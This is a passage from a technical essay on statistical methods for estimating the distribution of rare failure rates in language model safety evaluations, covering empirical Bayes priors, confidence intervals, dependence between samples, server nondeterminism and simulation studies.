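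Efron's method estimates the curve between zero and 1/T by extending it smoothly from the region where failures are common enough to observe. The estimate in this range depends on the grid's lowest rate and its spacing. If the lowest rate is 1%, the estimate gives every prompt at least a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 uses, whatever the data. Spacing matters because the penalty favours equal weight on every grid point. About 1% of the points fall below a rate of 1% on a grid with equal steps in p from 0% to 100%, compared with 25% on a grid with equal steps in the log odds from 0.01% to 99.99%.

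### Hierarchical models and the role of the prior

All of these methods fit binomial mixtures, which have two levels, the true rates and the counts. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) explicitly describe language model benchmarks with a hierarchical model of this kind. They note that item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate the difficulty of test questions, is a special case in which the distribution of true rates has a particular form.

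A two-level model can still count sampling noise twice. To estimate the standard error of a benchmark's average score, Zhang and colleagues split the score's variance into a part from sampling and a part from differences between prompts. For the second part they use the variance of the raw rates, which already includes sampling noise. In the example of 1,000 prompts, this would make the standard error 6% too large, or 34% too large if all the prompts were identical. Their own experiments used 50 samples per prompt and questions that varied widely in difficulty, so the overestimate there was probably small.

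A Bayesian analysis uses the rate distribution as a prior, meaning a description of how likely each true rate is before the evaluator sees a unit's own samples. Combining it with the unit's count gives the posterior distribution. If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, a unit with x failures in T samples has a beta posterior with parameters a + x and b + T − x. Its mean is

(a + x)/(a + b + T)

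An empirical Bayes analysis estimates a and b from all the units and then treats them as known. A fully Bayesian hierarchical model instead gives a and b their own prior and averages over the values that are plausible given the data.

Some evaluators instead choose the prior in advance and apply it to every unit separately. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, do this for mathematics benchmarks. Their default for right-or-wrong answers is a uniform prior, which is a beta distribution with a = b = 1. Compare it with a prior fitted to a population of mostly safe prompts, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.95, for a prompt that shows no failures in five samples:

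| After 0 failures in 5 samples | Separate uniform prior | Fitted prior |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 1/7 = 14.3% | 0.05/6 = 0.8% |
| Probability that the true rate exceeds 5% | 74% | about 5% |

The estimates differ by a factor of 17 even though the prompt's data are the same. The fitted prior reflects the other prompts, 89% of which also had no failures.

Applying a uniform prior independently to 1,000 prompts amounts to assuming with near certainty that their average failure rate is about 50%. In a population that follows the fitted prior, the average true rate is 5%, but the posterior means computed separately under uniform priors average 17.9%. This bias would badly distort an estimate of how many prompts are dangerous. It does little harm when the goal is to rank models, as it is for Hariri and colleagues, who show that a uniform prior ranks models in exactly the same order as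 their average scores.

They also suggest using results from a related model, such as an older version, as prior data for each question. In effect, D earlier samples of a question count as D additional samples now. That could help with rare failures, but only if the update did not change how often they occur. Updates intended to improve safety are supposed to change this.

In a hierarchical model with thousands of prompts, the prior on a and b usually has little influence because the counts determine both fairly well, but it has more influence when the units are a few dozen models. A prior on the share π of units that never fail can matter at any N. If the likelihood is nearly the same at 0% and 53%, the posterior for π will mostly reflect the prior. The choice between a beta and a logit-normal shape can also matter at any N, as in Link's example, because a logit-normal density falls to zero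 as p approaches zero and a beta density with a below 1 does not.

### Why posterior means are too narrow

Once each prompt has a posterior mean, it is natural to plot a histogram of them. Like the shrunken estimates in the normal example, they vary too little. The true variance has two parts:

Var(p) = Var(posterior means) + average posterior variance

A histogram of posterior means shows less spread than the true rates have. With a Beta(a, b) prior and T samples per prompt, each posterior mean's distance from the overall mean is the raw rate's distance multiplied by T/(T + a + b). This factor is also the reliability, which is the share of the variance in raw rates that comes from true differences between prompts. The variance of the posterior means is the true variance multiplied by the reliability.

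In the example of 1,000 prompts, reliability is 5/6. The posterior mean is 1.7% for a prompt with no failures and 85% for one that failed every time. These are the lowest and highest possible values, so the histogram has no prompts below 1.7%, even though 62% of prompts have true rates of 1% or less.

| | Variance | Share at or below 1% | Share above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 0.045 | 62% | 1.4% |
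| Raw rates | 0.054 | 79% | 2.4% |
| Posterior means | 0.0375 | 0% | 0% |
| Constrained estimates | 0.045 | 79% | 2.4% |

Constrained estimates stretch the posterior means away from their average until their variance equals the estimated true variance. For a beta prior, each deviation from the average is divided by the square root of the reliability. The posterior means of 1.7% and 85% become 0.9% and 92%. This corrects the variance, but the estimates can still take only six values, so the shares at the two ends of the distribution are no better than those from the raw rates.

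For questions about the whole population, it is better to read the shares directly from the fitted rate distribution than to summarise each prompt by a single number. The evaluator can also draw one random value from each prompt's posterior and plot the draws. If the fitted prior is right, the draws have the same distribution as the true rates. Any one draw is a worse estimate of its own prompt's rate than the posterior mean, so a list of the most dangerous prompts should still use the posteriors.

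### Confidence intervals when the answer is only partly determined

If an evaluator bootstraps the beta-binomial fit, the estimated share of prompts that never fail will be exactly zero in every resample, so its interval will have zero width. The evaluator can't tell from the bootstrap that a different model would have fitted just as well.

Ignatiadis and Wager (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Analysis*, construct intervals that allow for this. An earlier version, *Bias-Aware Confidence Intervals for Empirical Bayes Analysis* (2019), describes the main steps for data with normal errors. The analyst first chooses a broad class of possible prior distributions, which must be convex, meaning that a mixture of any two members is also a member. The analyst then corrects a rough first estimate with an average, over all units, of some function of their data. This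 function is chosen to balance random error against the largest bias that any distribution in the class could cause. Finally, the analyst widens the interval to cover that largest bias.

In a simulation with 10,000 units, Ignatiadis and Wager compared bias-aware 90% intervals with intervals from Efron's spline model, which allow for random error but not for bias. The spline intervals were much narrower, and when the true effects formed two well-separated groups, they still contained the truth about as often as they should. When many true effects lay close to zero, their coverage fell to almost 0%. Adding more spline curves improved the coverage, but with many curves the intervals became wider than the bias-aware ones, and an analyst could not tell from the data how many to use. The bias-aware intervals are valid only if the chosen class contains the truth, so Ignatiadis and Wager suggest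 trying several classes to see how much the interval changes.

For failure counts, an evaluator can get a cautious interval by widening the linear programming bounds to cover every count distribution that the sample does not rule out. With more prompts, the interval shrinks, but only to the range that T samples per prompt allow.

The width of this range depends heavily on the question. Five samples per prompt determine exactly the average true failure rate of prompts that pass four samples, because the fifth sample tests it. By symmetry, this average is (81/5)/(790 + 81/5), or 2.0%. For the 790 prompts that passed all five samples, the average is not determined exactly, but it lies between 1.65% and 1.69% over all rate distributions that fit the expected counts. The probability that one of these 790 prompts never fails can be anything from 0% to 91%.

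*Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Xie, 2026) proves a related result for normal errors. Posterior means are relatively easy to estimate without assuming a shape for the prior, while estimates of posterior quantiles, which mark the ends of an interval for a single unit, can converge only at a logarithmic rate, so even a thousandfold increase in the number of units improves them only modestly. In Xie's simulations, intervals based on estimated quantiles still came close to their intended coverage and were much shorter than intervals that use each unit's data alone.

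*Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2022) describes a more cautious method, with intervals centred on the usual shrunken estimates but wide enough to have the right coverage for any distribution of true values. The guarantee applies on average across units, so the interval for an unusually dangerous unit may miss its true value more often than the stated error rate. The method also assumes normal errors, but the error in a failure rate estimated from five yes-or-no samples is far from normal when the prompt rarely fails. The intervals are better suited to comparing models or deployments with hundreds of samples each.

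## Autocorrelation and dependence between samples

When we fit a rate distribution to failure counts, we assume that each unit's T samples are independent. The order of the failures then adds no information beyond their number. Okui and Yanagi do not assume independence, and their method uses the order to estimate each unit's autocorrelation. Failure records are usually too short for this, but dependence still matters because it can make identical units look different.

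### When order carries information

Suppose an evaluator sends the same prompt to a model in five separate requests. The model generates each response from the same text, with new random choices and no access to the other responses. The order of the responses therefore doesn't matter, and the true autocorrelation is zero at every distance. Unless something changes on the server between requests, any pattern in the order is due to chance.

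The order of samples matters when earlier outcomes influence later ones or when conditions change over time. In a conversation, the model's previous turns are part of the input for its next one. An agent, meaning a model that uses software tools to work through a task, starts each step with the files and settings left by earlier steps. Over months of monitoring, a deployment's users, instructions and underlying model may all change.

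Evaluation software can also create dependence by accident. If it stores its first response to a prompt and reuses it whenever the same prompt comes up, the five samples are copies of a single response, and the correlation between them is 1.

### Autocorrelation in short yes-or-no records

The estimated autocorrelation at distance one is the autocovariance of neighbouring outcomes divided by the variance, r(1 − r). A unit with no failures has a variance of zero, so its autocorrelation is undefined. At a true failure rate of 1%, the autocorrelation is undefined for this reason in 95% of prompts with five samples and 22% of prompts with 150.

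A prompt with one failure in five samples has a raw failure rate of 0.2, so the failure deviates from the mean by 0.8 and every other outcome by −0.2. The product of the deviations is −0.16 for a neighbouring pair that includes the failure and 0.04 for any other neighbouring pair. If the failure comes first or last, the four products average −0.01, and dividing by the variance of 0.16 gives an estimated autocorrelation of −0.0625. If it comes anywhere in between, they average −0.06, which gives −0.375. With independent samples, the failure is equally likely to be in any of the five positions, so the estimate averages −0.25, although the true autocorrelation is zero.

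The same bias appears for any number of failures. A unit's deviations from its own mean add up to zero, so the sum of their squares plus the sum of their products over all ordered pairs of different samples is also zero. The average product of two different samples' deviations is therefore −r(1 − r)/(T − 1). If the samples are independent, neighbouring pairs have the same expected product as other pairs, and the estimated autocorrelation averages exactly −1/(T − 1) wherever it is defined.

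The half-panel jackknife should remove such a bias, but it needs usable estimates from the half records. In a record of two samples, the autocorrelation is defined only if exactly one of them is a failure. The deviations are then ½ and −½, their product is −¼, the variance is ¼, and the estimate is −1. With four samples per unit, each half record has two samples, so its estimate is either −1 or undefined, even if the true autocorrelation is 0.9. The jackknife therefore just doubles the full-record average and adds 1.

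| Samples per unit | Share undefined at a 1% failure rate | Average estimate (truth is 0) | Average after the jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | −0.333 | +0.333 |
| 5 | 95% | −0.250 | +0.250 |
| 10 | 90% | −0.111 | +0.028 |
| 20 | 82% | −0.053 | +0.006 |
| 150 | 22% | −0.007 | +0.0001 |

With ten or more samples, the jackknife corrects the average autocorrelation quite well, but the distribution of autocorrelations across units is harder to estimate. A prompt with two failures in 150 samples has an estimated autocorrelation of about 0.50 if the failures are consecutive and about −0.01 if they are not. If the samples are independent, 1.3% of such prompts will have consecutive failures by chance, and a density plot would show them as a small group of highly persistent prompts. Okui and Yanagi say that they need many samples per unit to estimate each unit's autocorrelation, and even 150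 is not many when failures are rare.

### Persistence or differences between units

An evaluator might avoid these problems by pooling all the prompts and measuring how often one failure follows another, but economists have long known that such a pattern can have more than one cause. People who were unemployed last year are more likely to be unemployed this year, perhaps because unemployment itself damages their prospects, or perhaps because some people had worse prospects all along. In work on employment around 1980, the economist James Heckman called the first explanation true state dependence and the second spurious state dependence.

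The earlier example of 1,000 prompts whose true rates follow a beta distribution with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9 shows how large the spurious effect can be. Suppose all samples are independent. The average failure rate is 10%, and the chance that a randomly chosen prompt fails twice in a row is E[p²], or 5.5%. The probability of a failure right after a failure is then 0.055/0.1 = 55%, but after an acceptable response it is only 0.045/0.9 = 5%. Failures are 11 times as likely after a failure, although no response has influenced any other, because a prompt that has just failed probably has a high failure rate.

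The gap between the two probabilities, here 50 percentage points, is the correlation between neighbouring outcomes in the pooled data. If the samples are independent, this correlation equals Var(p)/[m(1 − m)], where m is the average failure rate, so it measures the true spread, not persistence.

The order of outcomes within each unit can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a prompt fails twice in three samples. If the samples are independent, the acceptable response is equally likely to come first, second or third, whatever the prompt's true failure rate, and this also holds for any mixture of prompts. If one failure makes the next sample more likely to fail, the two failures will be next to each other more than two-thirds of the time.

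For longer records, the evaluator can shuffle the outcomes within each unit many times and check whether the real records contain more adjacent failures than the shuffled ones. Shuffling leaves every raw rate unchanged, so differences between units can't affect the comparison, and the bias of −1/(T − 1) is the same for real and shuffled records. Short records contain little information for this test. In the example with five samples, only 186 of the 1,000 prompts have both failures and acceptable responses. Of the 45 with exactly two failures, chance alone would make the failures adjacent in 18.

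A steady trend can also produce a positive result. If a model's failure rate rises as a conversation gets longer, failures will bunch towards the end even if none of them causes another.

### Do errors cause more errors in long tasks?

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs. For software engineering and computer use, they had labels marking each step as correct or incorrect, and they calculated how often an error followed each kind of step. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) contains a similar calculation for the steps of written reasoning:

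| Task | Error rate after a correct step | Error rate after an error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (Rahman and colleagues) | 3.0% | 40.4% | 13.7 |
| Computer use (Rahman and colleagues) | 5.3% | 58.1% | 10.9 |
| Written reasoning (*The Deterministic Horizon*) | 3.1% | 8.9% | 2.9 |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that one wrong step makes the next step 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. But they seem to have pooled runs that differ in task and model. Their figures for computer use are almost the same as the 5% and 55% in the beta example, where errors have no effect on later steps. Some of the effect is surely real, since an agent that has deleted a file will struggle with every later step that needs it, but its size can't be measured from the two error rates alone. Shuffling the step labels within each run would help to separate the effect of earlier errors from differences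 between runs.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also reports that the error rate increases with depth in the reasoning, and this trend may account for part of its smaller ratio.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection when they review such evidence in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They point out that errors are not randomly distributed across tasks, so task difficulty may partly explain why errors cluster. They consider a causal reading justified for two of the studies. One of these compared repeated runs of the same model on the same task and found that an unusual tool call raised the chance of another by 22.7 percentage points.

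The other is an experiment by Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters that were nearly perfect when the history was correct. Differences in difficulty could not explain this drop, because the researchers decided which histories contained errors.

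The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with "thinking" enabled, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training by trial and error may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern, or that earlier turns influence them less when the reasoning from those turns is dropped. Persistence therefore depends on the model and set-up, so an evaluator can't assume that its size in one system applies to another.

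*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found a more specific kind of persistence in small models working as agents. On a large fraction of test items, with the earlier steps held fixed, repeating a failed tool call became the most likely next action, though that call was never the most likely action before it failed. A general tendency to copy recent text would also make the correct action more likely, since it usually differs from the failed call in only one detail, but the probability of the failed call rose more.

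Success can persist too. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on chains of up to 20 linked tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the tasks when it attempted them separately. If failures were independent, it should have completed 0.949²⁰, or 35%, of the full chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap is an artefact of the grading. The rest is probably because a model that copes with the early tasks in a session tends to cope with the later ones.

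When failures cluster in this way, the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ overestimates the chance of at least one failure in k uses, because the same number of failures falls into fewer sessions. Suppose an agent fails at 10% of steps, each step depends only on the one before, and the autocorrelation between consecutive steps is 0.5. The failure rate after a correct step is then 5%, and the chance of at least one failure in 20 steps is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95¹⁹, or 66%. The formula, which assumes independent steps, gives 88%.

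### How dependence creates false spread

Let ρ be the correlation between two samples from the same unit, averaged over all pairs. The variance of the raw rate is the sum of T variances and T(T − 1) covariances, divided by T². Each variance is p(1 − p), and the covariances average ρp(1 − p). For a unit with true rate p, this gives

Var(r) = p(1 − p) × [1 + (T − 1)ρ]/T

With ρ = 0, this is the usual binomial noise. If ρ is positive, the noise is larger, and an evaluator who subtracts only p(1 − p)/T counts the excess noise as differences between units.

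In practice the evaluator does not know p and subtracts r(1 − r)/(T − 1), which dependence makes too small. The two errors add up to a simple result. The standard correction amounts to averaging the products of all pairs of samples from a unit, and each product averages p² + ρp(1 − p) instead of p². The corrected variance is therefore too high by

ρ × E[p(1 − p)]

The number of samples does not appear in this formula, so more samples help only if they lower the average correlation. The table shows the effect when every prompt has a true failure rate of 10%, so the true spread is zero. Its last column shows how many independent samples would be as informative about one prompt's rate as 150 dependent ones.

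| Correlation ρ | False standard deviation of true rates | Independent samples equivalent to 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 points | 131 |
| 0.01 | 3.0 points | 60 |
| 0.05 | 6.7 points | 18 |
| 0.2 | 13.4 points | 5 |

If the correlation between samples fades with distance, the false standard deviation shrinks as the record grows, because most pairs in a long record are far apart. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring samples and halves with each further step, the false standard deviation falls from 17 points with five samples to 3.5 points with 150. The half-panel jackknife lowers it to 0.6 points with 150 samples, because it multiplies only outcomes from different halves of the record, and very few of those are close together. This makes it the safer correction when dependence fades over time.

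Neither correction helps if all of a unit's samples share the same disturbance, such as a faulty server. Each pair is then equally correlated, so the order of the samples carries no information. Identical prompts whose failure rates vary between sessions produce the same distribution of counts as different prompts with stable rates. A beta-binomial fit to identical prompts with ρ = 0.05 would typically give a + b = 19, wrongly implying that the prompts differ. To detect the problem, the evaluator needs samples of the same prompt from at least two sessions.

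### Dependence from servers and over time

Separate requests are independent only if the system that answers them stays the same. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the system doesn't quite stay the same. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round each intermediate sum, a different order gives a slightly different total. At temperature zero, a tiny difference can decide which of two almost equally likely words comes next, and the rest of the response may then change.

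In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026), changing the batch flipped 0.51% of safety labels, compared with 0.14% of labels on capability tests. People checked 63 candidate flips by hand and found only 17 real changes in behaviour. Most of the others occurred because the automatic scoring reacted to a change in the wording of a refusal.

Small differences between runs have more chances to grow in longer responses. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), at most 1.5% of items changed result between two runs on short classification tasks, but up to 9.8% did on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with long worked answers.

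These flips matter most at temperature zero, where nearly all the variation between repeated samples comes from the server. At ordinary temperatures, rounding should change the probability of a failure only slightly, so it probably adds very little correlation.

The date is another condition that samples can share, since many systems insert it into the model's instructions. *Dating the Model* (2026) varied the date over a full year for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.78% of its mean, compared with 0.61% when only the batch size varied. This variation is small, but individual questions may shift more than the average, because gains and losses partly cancel in the average.

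Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, report a much larger effect. They gave GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for about three months, and attributed 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages to daily and weekly cycles. Judging by their figures, nearly all of the variance in those averages is probably noise. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten independent answers should have a variance of 0.0068. The reported results imply a variance of about 0.0069. The excess is within the margin of error, and corresponds to a correlation of only 0.002 or 0.003 between answers given at the same time. They also tested about 88 frequencies at the 5% level, so about four should have looked significant by chance, and six did. The study is better evidence that repeated samples of one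 prompt are nearly independent than that they follow a cycle.

Abrupt changes are a more serious risk. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 commercial language model API endpoints over more than four months. The checks tracked the probabilities each model gave for a single next word and found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. All but three of the changes affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be especially stable. If a model changes partway through a test, each prompt's results mix two true failure rates, and the raw rate estimates neither.

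Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that reduced the quality of its Claude models in August and September 2025. One fault sent some requests to the wrong type of server, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose first request went to a wrong server was likely to stay on it. Another fault produced errors only at certain batch sizes. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that providers lower quality when demand is high, but Anthropic says it never does this and that the faults alone were responsible.

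Sticky routing, which sends every request in a session to the same server, causes a shared disturbance that no correction can remove. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have a true failure rate of 10% on a normal server and 30% on a faulty one, and 16% of sessions land on a faulty server. If the evaluator opens one session per prompt and takes all its samples there, the correlation between samples is about 0.05, and failure rates appear to vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 7.3 percentage points. If each request is routed separately, the average failure rate is still 13.2%, but the samples are independent and the false spread disappears.

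Evaluators can reduce the risk by sampling every prompt once per session, and starting new sessions until each prompt has T samples, rather than finishing one prompt before starting the next. A disturbance that affects all prompts alike in one session then shifts the average but adds little to the spread. A disturbance confined to one session also cannot correlate a prompt's samples, because each sample comes from a different session.

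## Simulations with known true rates

In a real evaluation, nobody knows the true rates, so nobody can check an estimate against them. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true rates, generates data from them and compares the estimate with the truth. Repeating this thousands of times shows the estimate's bias, how much it varies from one dataset to the next, and its coverage, which is how often its confidence interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. The results apply only to data like the simulated data.

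### Densities from 12 to 96 observations per unit

Okui and Yanagi simulated continuous measurements, not yes-or-no outcomes. Each unit had its own mean, variance and autocorrelation, and each observation depended on the previous one plus normal noise. The true means followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the variances lay between 0 and 3, and the autocorrelations averaged −1/3. They simulated 5,000 datasets for each combination of 250, 500 or 1,000 units and 12, 24, 48 or 96 observations per unit.

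They estimated each density at the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% quantiles of the true distribution. As a benchmark, they also estimated it from the true values, which are known only in a simulation. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals with 1,000 units.

| Density of | T | Uncorrected | Half-panel jackknife | Third-order jackknife | From true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means, at the 40% quantile | 12 | 62% | 85% | 91% | 92% |
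| | 24 | 78% | 89% | 92% | 91% |
| | 96 | 88% | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| Variances, at the 20% quantile | 12 | 1% | 9% | 78% | 93% |
| | 24 | 10% | 67% | 95% | 93% |
| | 96 | 83% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Autocorrelations, at the 40% quantile | 12 | 77% | 46% | 88% | 95% |
| | 24 | 83% | 93% | 94% | 95% |
| | 96 | 95% | 95% | 96% | 95% |

For means, the corrections work well even with 12 observations. The third-order jackknife reaches 91%, and an analyst who knew the true means would reach only 92%. But this case is easy because negative autocorrelation makes successive errors partly cancel. The noise in a 12-observation mean has a variance of only about 0.10, while the true variance is 1, so reliability is about 91%, compared with 28% in the earlier example of two groups of prompts with five samples each. Dependence between samples in AI evaluations is more likely to be positive, which would make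 the noise larger.

The bias also depends on which part of the distribution the analyst estimates. At the 20% quantile of the means, the uncorrected intervals already have 90% coverage with 12 observations. This is because noise flattens a density most where it curves most, and a normal curve is nearly straight around its 20% quantile.

For variances, the half-panel jackknife raises coverage from 1% to 9% with 12 observations, but it makes the bias worse. The true density at the 20% quantile is 0.646. The uncorrected estimate is too high by 0.176 on average and the corrected one by 0.223. Coverage improves only because the corrected estimate varies more, which makes its intervals wider.

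The jackknife correction raised the bias from 0.176 to 0.223, so by its formula the half records must have a bias of 0.129. The correction works if halving the record doubles the bias, but here halving reduced it. Short records make the estimated variances too low, so their whole distribution shifts downwards. The density at a fixed point probably rises as the distribution's peak approaches that point and falls once the peak has passed it.

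The same calculation explains the drop from 77% to 46% for autocorrelations. The bias is −0.030 in the half records and 0.059 in the full records, and the jackknife extrapolates this increase further, to 0.148. With 24 observations per unit, this problem largely disappears.

A correction can improve coverage without making the estimate more accurate. For the density of variances with 12 observations, the third-order jackknife gives intervals with much better coverage, but its root mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation, is 0.188, compared with 0.182 without correction. With 24 observations, the jackknife also reduces the error, from 0.147 to 0.104.

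The half-panel jackknife is sometimes better than the third-order version. For the 80% quantile of autocorrelations with 12 observations, the half-panel version reduces the bias from −0.237 to −0.024, but the third-order version only reduces it to −0.110. Okui and Yanagi advise computing both, which seems sensible because an analyst with real data could not tell which to trust.

Adding units makes the uncorrected intervals worse, as the theory predicts. With 12 observations per unit, their coverage for the density of variances falls from 30% with 250 units to 11% with 500 and 1% with 1,000, while the bias stays almost the same.

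The simulations also show that the ratio N²/T³, which should approach zero, does little by itself to predict how well an interval will perform. With 1,000 units and 12 observations, the ratio is 579 for all three quantities, yet half-panel coverage at the points in the table ranges from 9% to 85%. With 48 observations, the ratio falls to 9, about the same as for 5,694 prompts with 150 samples each, and half-panel coverage is between 89% and 95% at all 12 points that Okui and Yanagi examined. Density intervals for a benchmark of that size might therefore be acceptable where the distribution of failure rates is smooth, but it probably isn't smooth near zero.

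### Shares and variances from three to five observations

Jochmans and Weidner used much shorter records and noisier data. The true values in their simulations follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and each observation adds independent normal noise with variance 5. Reliability is 38% with three observations per unit, 44% with four and 50% with five. They tested true hypotheses, so a test at the 5% level should reject 5% of the time. The corrected shares in the table subtract a kernel estimate of the bias, and the corrected variance subtracts the estimated noise.

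| Rate of false rejection | 50 units, T = 3 | 100 units, T = 4 | 200 units, T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, uncorrected | 97% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Variance, corrected | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| Share below the 10th percentile, uncorrected | 48% | 70% | 93% |
| Share below the 10th percentile, corrected | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Share below the 30th percentile, uncorrected | 37% | 56% | 76% |
| Share below the 30th percentile, corrected | 10% | 9% | 10% |

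These results are surprisingly good for a theory that treats the noise as small. However, the corrected test at the 30th percentile still rejects about twice as often as it should, and it doesn't improve with the larger samples. The correction also makes the estimated distribution function more accurate overall. With 200 units and five observations each, it reduces the root mean squared error from 0.062 to 0.042.

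The ratios from the theory fit this pattern. Across the three designs, N/T², which matters without a correction, rises from 5.6 to 8, and the uncorrected tests get worse. N/T⁴, which matters after a correction, falls from 0.6 to 0.3. For a benchmark with 5,694 prompts, N/T⁴ is 9 with five samples per prompt, and bringing it down to 0.6 would take about ten samples per prompt. The simulations therefore do not cover thousands of units with five samples each, even for normal data.

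To check whether the corrections depend on normal noise, Jochmans and Weidner repeated the simulation with noise from a skew-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The corrected tests of the distribution function rejected between 5% and 11% of the time, much as before. With the skewness parameter they chose, 1, the noise has a standardised skewness of only 0.14, although they call it strongly skewed, and averaging several observations reduces the skewness further. With five samples, a prompt's raw failure rate has a skewness of 1.2 if its true rate is 10% and 4.4 if its true rate is 1%, so the test gives little evidence that the corrections work for rare failures.

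### Failure counts

Jochmans and Weidner simulate yes-or-no outcomes only in the design with uniform true rates described earlier. They plot the average deciles but give no rejection rates, so readers can assess bias but not the reliability of a test or interval.

There is less simulation evidence than one might expect for methods that fit the rate distribution directly. Vinayak and colleagues support nonparametric maximum likelihood with proofs, not simulations. Their error bound for short records, like Tian and colleagues' upper limit, is uninformative for 5,694 prompts with five samples each. With N prompts and T samples per prompt, one term in the bound grows like T × 2ᵀ/√N. Here that term is about 4 at 95% confidence, before any constants are included.

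Feng and colleagues simulated the beta-binomial fit with 159 prompts whose true failure rates follow a beta distribution with a = 0.4 and b = 4. About 30% of the simulated prompts have a true failure rate below 1%, so the simulation resembles a safety benchmark more closely than one with uniformly distributed rates does.

For 159 prompts, the standard large-sample formula for maximum likelihood gives a standard error for a of about 0.13 with five samples per prompt, 0.09 with ten, and 0.04 with unlimited samples. The true value of a is 0.4, so the standard error with five samples is about a third of the true value. With five samples per prompt, it would take about 2,000 prompts to estimate a as precisely as 159 prompts with unlimited samples.

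The predicted share of prompts with no failure in k uses falls roughly like k^(−a). An error of 0.13 in a therefore makes this share wrong by about a further 30% for every tenfold increase in k beyond the data.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied the same exponent without assuming a beta distribution. They proved that, under mild conditions, the share of units with no failure in k uses falls like k^(−a) for large k if and only if the density of true rates p near zero is proportional to p^(a−1).

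The simulations compared two ways to estimate the exponent. The usual method calculates the chance of at least one failure in k samples for several values of k, then fits a straight line to the negative logarithm of that chance against k on log-log axes. The line is accurate only for large k, but the data extend only to k = T. The alternative fits a flexible distribution to the failure counts. It groups together all units whose true rates are too low to measure, and the fitted distribution has to assign the correct total share of units to that group.

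To test both methods, Schaeffer and colleagues generated artificial data with a known exponent and kept only some of the units and samples. Fitting a distribution gave about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a straight line, so it needed 100 to 10,000 times less computing to be equally accurate. It also did well when the data came from a different family of distributions than the one fitted.

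The simulations are good evidence that fitting a distribution works better than fitting a line, but weaker evidence that the fitted distribution describes rare failures correctly. Every simulated population had a known exponent, so by the theorem in the same paper, its density near zero must have followed a power law. The extrapolation from measurable rates to very low ones therefore already had the correct form. A population in which some units never fail has no such exponent, because the share of units without failures levels off as samples increase instead of falling towards zero.

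### Combinations that the designs leave out

| Simulation | Outcomes | Units | Samples per unit | True rates near zero | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okui and Yanagi | continuous, dependent | 250 to 1,000 | 12 to 96 | does not apply | density at single points |
| Jochmans and Weidner, normal and skewed noise | continuous, independent | 50 to 200 | 3 to 5 | does not apply | distribution function, and variance with normal noise |
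| Jochmans and Weidner, uniform rates | yes-or-no | 50 and 100 | 5 and 10 | 1% of units below a rate of 1% | average deciles |
| Feng and colleagues | yes-or-no | 159 | 5 to 1,000 | 30% of units below a rate of 1% | a and b |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | yes-or-no | varied | varied | power law | exponent a |

The bias corrections have been tested most thoroughly on continuous data. The simulations with many true rates near zero test only fitted distributions, and their true rates have the kind of shape near zero that the method assumes. None of the simulations includes a point mass at zero or reports interval coverage for yes-or-no data. Only Okui and Yanagi's continuous series include dependence between samples.

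Some of the missing results can be calculated. Suppose an evaluator takes five samples per prompt from the earlier four-spike population, in which 72% of prompts never fail. As the number of prompts grew, a beta-binomial fit would converge to the beta distribution with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, which produces the same distribution of failure counts as the four-spike population. Its confidence interval for the risk over 100 uses would narrow around 41%, but the true risk is 28%.

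The coverage of the half-panel jackknife for failure counts is also easy to calculate. Suppose the true rates of 1,000 prompts follow that beta distribution, and an evaluator wants to estimate the share of prompts with a true rate of 1% or less. The true share is 62.1%. Binomial probabilities give the average and standard error of each estimate, and a normal approximation gives the coverage of a 95% interval.

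| Samples per prompt | Uncorrected share | Coverage | Jackknife share | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 72.7% | 0% | 67.8% | 8% |
| 24 | 68.0% | 2% | 63.2% | 90% |
| 48 | 63.5% | 85% | 59.0% | 58% |
| 96 | 59.3% | 56% | 55.0% | 2% |

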